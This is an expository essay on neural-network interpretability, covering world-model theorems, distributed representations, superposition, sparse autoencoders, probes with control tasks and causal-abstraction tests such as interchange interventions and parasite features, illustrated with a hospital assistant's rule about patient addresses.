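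The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door 50 times without ever knowing that it was at the door. The agent needs knowledge only to choose the colour of the light. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without knowing how the world works.

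Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take the more natural approach of recovering a model of what the agent will observe. (A POMDP is an environment whose state the agent can only partly observe.) They assume that the questioner can reset the environment and recreate the same history, and so can ask many questions from the same point. Recreating the history approximately takes far fewer attempts and adds a small, limited error.

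*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with a requirement that it do well on average. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. Suppose the event has a 75% chance. An agent that always bets on it wins 75% of the time, and one that bets against it a fraction *w* of the time wins 0.75 − 0.5*w* of the time. If the agent's win rate is within 10% of the best possible, *w* is at most 0.15.

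Nayebi applies the same reasoning to memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance of happening after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average when it could have won three-quarters of the time. An agent that wins more than half the time must remember something that distinguishes the two histories. This is a statistical version of the Myhill–Nerode argument that holds even if the agent makes occasional mistakes.

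Such bets needn't reveal the probabilities, since an agent would bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by having the agent choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. The conclusions also depend on which bets the agent faces, because the agent doesn't have to make a distinction that none of its bets depend on.

### Recovering a model without finding one inside

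Suppose someone uses an accurate model of the building to fill in a table of what the robot should do for every goal and history it could meet in a year, then deletes the model. This table is a patchwork, like the table of verdicts made with the three-notch wheel. But for that year, questions about the door still produce the same switch at 25 and the same estimate of 0.5, so the procedure recovers a model from the table as well as it does from a robot that plans.

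Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also say that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy depends on its activations. I think this second claim needs qualifying, because the estimate for the door comes from the robot's answers to many different questions, and the activations during any one question need only determine the answer to that question. The network's weights determine all the answers, so in that sense they contain the information, but this doesn't show where it is or whether any single mechanism uses it.

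The recovery also depends on the questioner knowing that the agent's failure rate is low, and that knowledge isn't in the agent. We would get numbers even from a robot that chose its lights by some arbitrary rule, but we could learn nothing about the door from them.

### A model of the world is not a copy of the specification

In Richens and colleagues' set-up, the goal is an input, so the agent doesn't have to store it, just as Bayle's animal doesn't have to memorise a score that is in front of its eyes. The theorem concerns what information about the world the agent needs to achieve whichever goal it receives. Richens and colleagues treat the environment, the goal and the policy as three separate items, and their procedure uses the goal and the policy to work out the environment.

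Harwood and colleagues' agent has a fixed goal that nobody gives it, and someone who knew nothing about the environment couldn't learn anything about that goal even from seeing the agent's whole policy. For them, every policy is equally likely to be best whatever the rewards are, as long as the rewards aren't all the same. Similarly, if a stranger presses a switch in a room you can't see, they may be turning a lamp on because they want light, or turning it off because they want darkness. You can't tell which they want without knowing what the switch does.

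The hospital's software could therefore contain an excellent model of its world without containing the hospital's rule. A model that predicts which replies would let someone find Mrs Hale's house is as useful for giving her address away as for protecting it.

The theorem also doesn't cover the rule "Never give out a patient's address". An agent that achieves one of the goals it covers does so in a finite number of steps, but no finite number of refusals completes this rule. Taken alone, the rule doesn't require a model of anything, because a program that never answers questions complies with it.

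## How a rule can be spread across a network

A network's weights determine its answers, but a rule that the answers follow needn't correspond to any particular weight. For example, a network may follow the rule "add *-ed* to form the past tense" through the combined effect of thousands of weights that also do other things. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether such a network contains the rule, starting with the case of English verbs.

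### Past tenses without a past-tense rule

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and an adjustable connection from every input to every output, 211,600 in all. Each unit stood for a combination of sound properties in three neighbouring positions, such as a vowel between two consonants, rather than for a whole verb or an ending. The network therefore represented each verb by turning on many units, each of which it also used for many other verbs. This is called a *distributed representation*.

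Training began with ten common verbs, eight irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. At first the network correctly formed the past tense of irregular verbs such as *come*. Soon after the new verbs were added, it began producing forms like *comed*, and with more training it mostly recovered. Children go through similar stages, and many psychologists had taken *comed* as a sign that a child had just discovered the *-ed* rule.

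The network contains no explicit statement of that rule. Training on each regular verb strengthens the connections from that verb's sounds to the sounds of the ending. Since verbs share sounds, a new verb activates many of these connections, and each makes the network slightly more likely to add the ending. The network leaves the ending off an irregular verb only if training has made the connections from that verb's particular combination of sounds strong enough to outweigh the combined effect.

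Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 and listed many faults in the network. It failed on about a third of new regular verbs, and for *mail* it produced *membled*. Because it received only sounds, it couldn't give *ring* and *wring* different past tenses. It could learn to reverse words, although no known language forms a past tense that way. *Comed* appeared just when the training switched from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, but the speech children hear has no such jump. Pinker and Prince concluded that speakers have a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones.

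Some of these objections have little to do with whether a system can follow a rule without storing it. For example, a rulebook that took only sounds as input couldn't be used to distinguish *ring* from *wring* either. The error *membled* is more relevant, because the rule applies to any regular verb, whatever it sounds like, while the network's answer depended on how closely a new verb resembled the verbs it was trained on. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a more modern network avoids most of the faults, so distributed representation doesn't make them inevitable.

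The 1986 network falls between the hospital's switch and its patchwork. Regular verbs share connections, but each verb uses a different selection of them, and irregular verbs use many of the same connections.

### Can a spread-out state have parts?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection, also in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts are built like sentences, this is because both thoughts use the same parts in different positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network's states have no such parts, it could have been able to represent one thought and not the other, so a theory that treats the mind as such a network doesn't explain why people always have both abilities. If the network's states do have parts and its operations respond to them, they argued, the network is merely the hardware for a symbol system.

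Paul Smolensky answered that a state can have parts without keeping them in separate places. In his method, each person and each role is a list of numbers. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the lover's role be (0.6, 0.8) and the loved one's (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the lover's role, multiply each of his numbers by each of the role's, which gives four numbers. Do the same for Mary in the other role, and add the two sets:

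$$\text{John loves Mary: } (1.4,\ 0.2,\ -0.2,\ 1.4)$$

$$\text{Mary loves John: } (1.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ -1.4)$$

Four units can hold these sums. All four are active in both sentences, and none is reserved for John or for the role of lover. A later layer with fixed weights can still recover who the lover is. It adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second, then does the same with the third and fourth. The first sentence gives (1, 1), which is John, and the second gives (1, −1), which is Mary.

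The recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. If the loved one's role were (1, 0) instead, reading the lover from "John loves Mary" would give (1.6, 0.4), which is John plus six-tenths of Mary. Smolensky thought symbolic rules describe real networks only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John isn't actually present in the four numbers, so he can't cause anything. That standard is too strict, because if the next layer's weights extract the lover, then changing who the lover is changes what happens next, and a separately stored symbol does no more than that. They also objected, more convincingly, that nothing forces a network to encode sentences this way, so Smolensky's method doesn't explain why every human mind has both abilities. Someone inspecting a particular network has the easier task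 of finding out whether that network encodes things this way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that does something similar. The task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether they show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if both differ. Some psychologists thought this required symbols and that networks would fail on unfamiliar objects. Geiger and others trained networks that handled such objects, then looked inside one for the two intermediate results that a symbolic procedure would compute, namely whether each pair matches. They couldn't find these results in any separate sets of units, but they found both after rotating the axes used to describe a layer's activations.

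### Features as directions

Many interpretability researchers now look for directions rather than units. The activations of a layer with *d* units define a point in *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights on the units, and the distance of the point along it measures how strongly some feature is present. In symbols, the *linear representation hypothesis* is that the activations *h* are roughly a sum of feature directions φ, each multiplied by its strength α:

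$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Barez and colleagues explain that features can still sometimes line up with single units because some networks apply a threshold to each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a special status. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total in which those axes have no special status, so features there may lie in any direction.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. *Superposition* is the encoding of more features than that, and its price is interference. The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

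$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the hospital's software uses the first direction for "asks for an address", the second for "asks about buses" and the third for "asks about visiting hours". To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up. Any two of these directions multiply to −½, so each reading is the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two:

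$$r_1 = a_1 - \tfrac12(a_2 + a_3)$$

A threshold then turns negative readings into zero.

| True strengths (address, bus, visiting) | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 0.4, 1, 0 | −0.1, 0.8, −0.7 | 0, 0.8, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the threshold removes the interference completely. With two at full strength, the network outputs the right two features, but each at half strength. The third row could represent the question about which bus to take to Mrs Hale's house, which is strongly about buses and only weakly a request for an address. The address feature disappears from the output. When all three features are fully active, their directions cancel, and the network represents the question the same way as a blank one.

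How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is active on 1% of questions, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred questions with any active feature has more than one. If each is active half the time, more than half of those questions do. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, a network encoded just two of them, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it encoded all five, in a pentagon.

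Large networks can represent many more features. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a network can represent far more than 1,000 features if few are active at once. The overlaps still add up, and a hundred other features at full strength would typically shift the reading of any one feature by about 0.3.

Whether large language models work this way is less certain. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition. But Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when features don't outnumber units, so it doesn't prove superposition.

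### Trying to pull the features apart

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. If *D* is the dictionary and *z* lists the strengths, the standard version minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or large strengths. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most and try to name what those texts have in common.

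The triangle shows why a preference for few features can help. Activations of (½, √3/2) could come from the address and bus features at full strength, or from both at double strength with visiting hours at full strength. Preferring fewer features selects the first answer, which recovers the full strengths where the threshold gave halves. But no method can distinguish three fully active features from none, because both give (0, 0). An autoencoder also predicts all the strengths in a single step instead of searching for the best answer each time, and in the triangle no step of the standard kind gives the right strengths for every pair.

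Researchers have used the method to extract millions of features from real language models. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable subject much more cleanly than individual units do, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The faults matter most to someone looking for a rule. In *splitting*, a feature that a small dictionary represents once becomes several in a larger one. One feature for the word "bank" might split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or uselessly into several detectors for the same word. In *absorption*, a feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Someone monitoring a feature for address requests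 could similarly miss questions about postcodes. Comparing the feature with a probe trained on the same concept can reveal such gaps.

The results also depend on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, but rare ones often don't, so a feature for a rule about rare situations may be found in one run and missed in another. A dictionary with a better reconstruction score also isn't reliably more useful for other tasks. A dictionary entry is therefore a hypothesis about the network, which an inspector has to test with an intervention.

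### Does all computation go through nameable features?

Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that this plan assumes much more than the evidence supports. Many experiments support a weak linear hypothesis, that *some* features are directions, but the plan requires a strong one, that nearly *all* features are. It also requires each feature to have a meaning people can understand in isolation.

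Smith gives the example of a loop counter, the number a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. A network could represent this count with a direction, but looking at the texts that activate it wouldn't explain much, because the count doesn't correspond to anything in the text. A bigger dictionary of features may not help either. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features describe it fully, but a large enough dictionary could list all nine combinations, such as "red circle", which wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

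Smith also applies Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess-playing network probably represents the board explicitly, but it may have nothing that represents the rule about how knights move, only a collection of circuits that together produce legal knight moves. A search for "the knight feature" would then fail even though the network follows the rule perfectly. Fodor had already allowed for such systems in 1987. Even when a search finds a genuine feature, it may not be clear what the feature represents. A direction for Arabic text, for example, might respond to the language or just to the alphabet.

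Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models encode the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A circle suits counting days, since moving forward two days is a turn of two-sevenths of the way round, which takes Saturday to Monday. Neither dimension means much alone. But this departs only modestly from the linear picture, because linear methods can still find the plane that contains the circle.

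Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained a small network to repeat sequences. The network gave each symbol a direction and used magnitude to record position. Suppose the magnitude is 1 for the first position and shrinks to a tenth with each later position. The sequence A, B, A then has a magnitude of 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. The second decimal place of A's magnitude shows whether A comes third. Magnitudes of 0.01 and 0.11 mean it does, but 0.1, which lies between them, means it doesn't, so no single threshold along A's direction gives the right answer.

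In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues cited further work on curved and multi-part encodings and treated the hypothesis that encodings are linear as a useful approximation that fails in some settings. Their view seems right, and it counts against any safety check that relies on a complete list of directions.

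### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary training tends to split one idea into several disconnected copies (fracture) and to tie unrelated ideas together (entanglement). They call this the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*. They contrast such representations with a *unified factored* representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and can vary independent things separately.

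The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows everything the network does. Each internal unit's activations across all the pixels can also be displayed as a picture.

One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software made new ones by altering and combining the networks behind the favourites, sometimes adding units. Over many generations, this produced a picture of a skull, which nobody had been aiming for at the start. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layout random weights and trained it to copy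 the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections, and the resulting picture looked identical.

The evolved network's units showed left-right symmetry from early on, and some corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained copy's units showed irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only in the final layer. A unit that computes a bell curve of horizontal position can account for the evolved network's symmetry, because it has the same value at equal distances left and right of centre. Any later unit that gets its horizontal information only from that unit has to treat the two sides alike.

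Next, Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another produced a wink. In a similar network for an apple, changing a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained copies, such changes mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but published the full set.

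The trained network might still look orderly under a different choice of axes, as Geiger's did after a rotation. Kumar and colleagues tried one standard change of axes and found slightly more order, but far less than in the evolved network. They also varied the weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and again only the evolved skull changed in sensible ways. They acknowledge that they didn't try every possible rotation.

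The cause may be the set-up rather than gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, and it developed partly symmetrical units. They also took a trained network with 5,477 weights and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which left 343 weights and a clearer structure. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights didn't produce this structure, and it also depended on having a number of layers that suited the picture. Their score is the share of weights that can change slightly without making the object unrecognisable to an AI judge. This measures robustness, so a weight with almost no effect would count as much as one that opens a mouth in the picture.

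Two of the hypothesis's original proponents have since found another way to make gradient descent produce more orderly networks. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that compresses the first one's activations, and penalised the first for patterns that compress badly. Networks trained to draw a butterfly became visibly more regular inside, though not from every random start, and the best examples drew the butterfly's body slightly less well. The penalty also helped with division modulo 97. Without it, a network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems typically needed 98,000 steps before it could solve the other half. With the most effective version of the penalty it needed 8,000, but some other versions often prevented the network from learning to solve them at all.

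Another objection is that results from a single picture may not apply to language models, which see vast numbers of examples and may be forced to unify what they learn. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They admit that this could mean either that GPT-4 has one procedure for adding or that it has more separate ones that cover more cases, and its answers alone can't show which.

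Both networks give the right colour at all 65,536 pixels of the skull, and a tester can check every one, so the disorder makes no difference to compliance. It matters when someone changes the network. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates this with the V-shaped function *y* = |*x*|. A hand-built network can compute both arms of the V with a single shared slope. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks to a new slope and back on the right arm only, then tested the left. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better than ordinary trained ones, as long as the changes were small enough to suit their structure.

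That damage comes from entanglement, where weights for one arm also affect the other in unhelpful ways. Fracture alone wouldn't cause it. If the two arms had completely separate weights, retraining the right arm would leave the left unchanged, as in the patchwork, and the new slope wouldn't carry over to the left.

### When spreading a rule makes it harder to check

A rule can involve many units and still be checkable. A network could compute the average of a thousand activations and refuse to answer whenever that average exceeds some limit. Each unit would have little effect on its own, but an inspector could read the calculation off the weights in minutes. The work takes longer if the inspector must first find the right direction, as in the network that compared pairs, but the inspector can still test the result by intervening along that direction.

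Overlap makes features harder to interpret because one that can be read correctly when active alone may be misread when other features are active too. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and ordinary test questions contain few of these combinations. Fracture makes the result of disabling a component harder to interpret because other copies of the same mechanism may take over.

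When encodings are curved, the inspector has to consider more ways of translating activations into features. Allowing every translation would make the test uninformative, because a theorem shows that sufficiently flexible translations can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. The inspector therefore has to limit the translations in advance, and may miss a rule that the network encodes in a way those limits exclude.

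## How researchers test whether a network represents a rule

Researchers can look for a rule in a network by reading its activations or by changing them. They usually start by reading them with a probe because this is easier, though it gives weaker evidence.

### What a probe can learn by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations. They trained probes on about 40,000 English sentences to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was from its activations. A linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each category and picks the category with the largest sum, was right 97.2% of the time.

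A probe's high score at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's activations doesn't prove that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The activations for "dog" might only identify the word, and the probe could have learned from its own training examples that "dog" is a noun. As long as the activations distinguish the inputs, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling of those inputs.

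Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each probe a *control task*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammatical information in ELMo's representations doesn't help predict these categories, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's category. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

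| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Comparing selectivity, which is accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones, can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to identify.

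Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that such a control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how compactly someone could transmit the labels to a person who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

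The best control depends on which shortcut is likely to raise a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would recover a correct answer when researchers patched them in. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

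Even a perfectly controlled probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. If researchers added a unit that computes *a* + *b* but has no outgoing connections, the probe would decode the sum from that unit without error, even though the unit can't affect the network's output.

Researchers can go one step further and erase what a probe reads. If *w* is the direction a probe uses and *h* the activations, then

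$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

has nothing left along that direction. If the network then does worse at its task, the erased information probably mattered, unless the erasure damaged something else as well. If the network does just as well, Barez and colleagues point out, it may still be using another copy of the information.

### Swapping an intermediate result

A better test replaces the information with a different value and checks for a specific wrong answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, *a* + *b* + *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b* at some location inside it, then adds *c*. The test is called an *interchange intervention*, and He and colleagues used it on their odd-or-even networks. It has three steps:

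1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations.

The hypothesis predicts that the network will now output 9 + 3 = 12, which is wrong for both inputs. If the location were the disconnected unit, the output would still be 6.

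An output of 12 isn't decisive, though. Each digit in the second input is three more than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds six. A network that began with *b* + *c* would also output 12 if the location held that sum. Taking the recorded activations from (4, 7, 9) instead separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (4, 7, 9) |
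|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 20 |

So one swap is never enough. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network gives the predicted output for every pair, and the same holds for the location that stores *c*, then the two-step procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In general, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the matching changes inside the network.

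Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

Accuracy after swaps of internal values can be low even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network gives the wrong output for six of them, a score of 81.25%. A training step that penalises wrong outputs after swaps raises the score to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary outputs.

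Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly matched a step-by-step logical procedure for the task. An older kind of network, which got 46% right, showed no such match.

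A perfect score doesn't establish that the network has added *a* and *b* by that point. If the location only holds copies of both digits, overwriting 1 and 2 with 4 and 5 also leads to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the same is true for every other pair of inputs. A look-up table with 1,000 stored answers would also pass if the location held the first two digits of the entry to look up. An inspector can rule out these possibilities by comparing inputs with equal sums. The 100 possible pairs of digits have only 19 different sums, and if 4 and 5 leave the location in the same state as 2 and 7, later parts of the network can't use that location to treat the two pairs differently. That shared state would be a causal common factor of the kind Davies required.

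*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. One algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was the total, scored perfectly in every layer. That score is weak evidence about when GPT-2 adds the numbers, because a swap that carries over everything about the second input will produce that input's answer whether or not the network has added them yet. Algorithms with a partial sum reached only middling scores in layers 5 to 11, which suggests that the network doesn't move from one step to the next at a definite layer.

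### Choosing what to swap

So far the location has been a set of units, but networks often encode a variable in a direction that involves many units. An *alignment map* translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The inspector swaps values in those coordinates and translates the result back into activations.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations *a* + *b* + *c* and *a* + *b* − *c*, and the network's output copies the first. The input (1, 2, 3) gives activations of 6 and 0, and (4, 5, 6) gives 15 and 3. Running the first input with the first unit's activation taken from the second input produces 15. Swapping only the second unit's activation leaves the output at 6. Neither result is the 12 (9 + 3) expected from swapping *a* + *b*, so neither unit seems to hold that sum. But half the sum of the two activations is *a* + *b*, and half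 their difference is *c*. For the first input, both values are 3. Replacing *a* + *b* with 9, its value for the second input, and converting back gives activations of 12 and 6. The output is then 12, as predicted.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds such coordinates automatically. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the alignment map, usually a rotation, until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

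The two-unit layer also shows how the choice of map can decide the result. Its first unit already holds the finished total, which the output only copies. Swapping that unit supports the hypothesis that the addition is finished by this layer, while swapping half the sum supports the hypothesis that the network still has to add *c*. Both hypotheses pass on every pair of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar example with a circuit that checks whether two pairs either both match or both don't. The circuit computes whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is, but never whether the right pair matches. A change of coordinates turns it into a circuit that computes whether the right pair matches, because the final answer and the left pair's result together determine the right pair's result.

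### With unrestricted maps, every network passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that the test becomes worthless if the alignment map may be any reversible function. For any algorithm and any network, some map makes the network pass every swap, provided that:

- the inputs form a list that someone could in principle count through, as all strings of text do
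- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it
- the network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network already performs the task correctly.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

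The adding network shows why the theorem holds. Since its activations identify the whole input, a map can decode (1, 2, 3) from them, compute 1 + 2, and put the result in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. The inspector then replaces that result with 9, the corresponding sum for (4, 5, 6). No real input produces this combination of coordinates, so we can define the map to translate it back into any unused activations, including some that make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. Because the map does the addition, the network itself could be a look-up table.

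Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity to see whether they could find one that worked, since the theorem shows only that such a map exists. Their first task was the one described earlier, judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, a small trained network matched the expected algorithm well in its first two layers and much worse in its third, which seemed to reveal where the network kept its intermediate results. With complex maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

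The second task used sentences such as "Ann and Bob were in the shop, and Bob gave a pen to", which should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. With a complex map, accuracy after swaps was 100% on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

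The researchers then followed one model, with 410 million weights, through training. It began to manage the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close only once training had finished, and their scores roughly followed the model's own. A simpler map seems to be enough once the network itself does more of the computation.

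This suggests a remedy like Hewitt and Liang's, which is to run the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and count only the trained network's improvement over that copy. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more meaningful but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps may have been doing part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

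The exception was an algorithm that copies the first of the four objects and then computes the answer from it. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the match that the theorem guarantees. A search can fail even when a map provably exists, so a failed search doesn't show that there is no map.

### Linear maps can mislead too

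Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps or rotations isn't enough to answer this objection, although that restriction fits the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions.

One thought experiment adds a unit to an English language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no outgoing connections. The unit is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Its value is −0.5 for both phrases, and the model switches to a plural verb above zero. The experimenter takes the activations for a sentence about a man and replaces their component along the diagonal between these two directions with the component from a sentence about a woman. The sentences differ by 2 on the unused unit and not at all on the verb direction, so the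 replacement adds 1 to each. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

The model does not make verbs plural for women, though anyone who looked only at the swap would conclude that it does. The inspector's map, rather than anything in the model, connects the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, and they found one for this absurd rule in a real Pythia model without adding any units.

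Their other example is a rule that a researcher might well propose. When Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, adds 27 and 64, it might represent whether the ones column carries. If so, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't make this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. So the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated, but anyone claiming to have found the mechanism now needs to show that this happened.

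As with the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a successful change needs a removal test alongside it.

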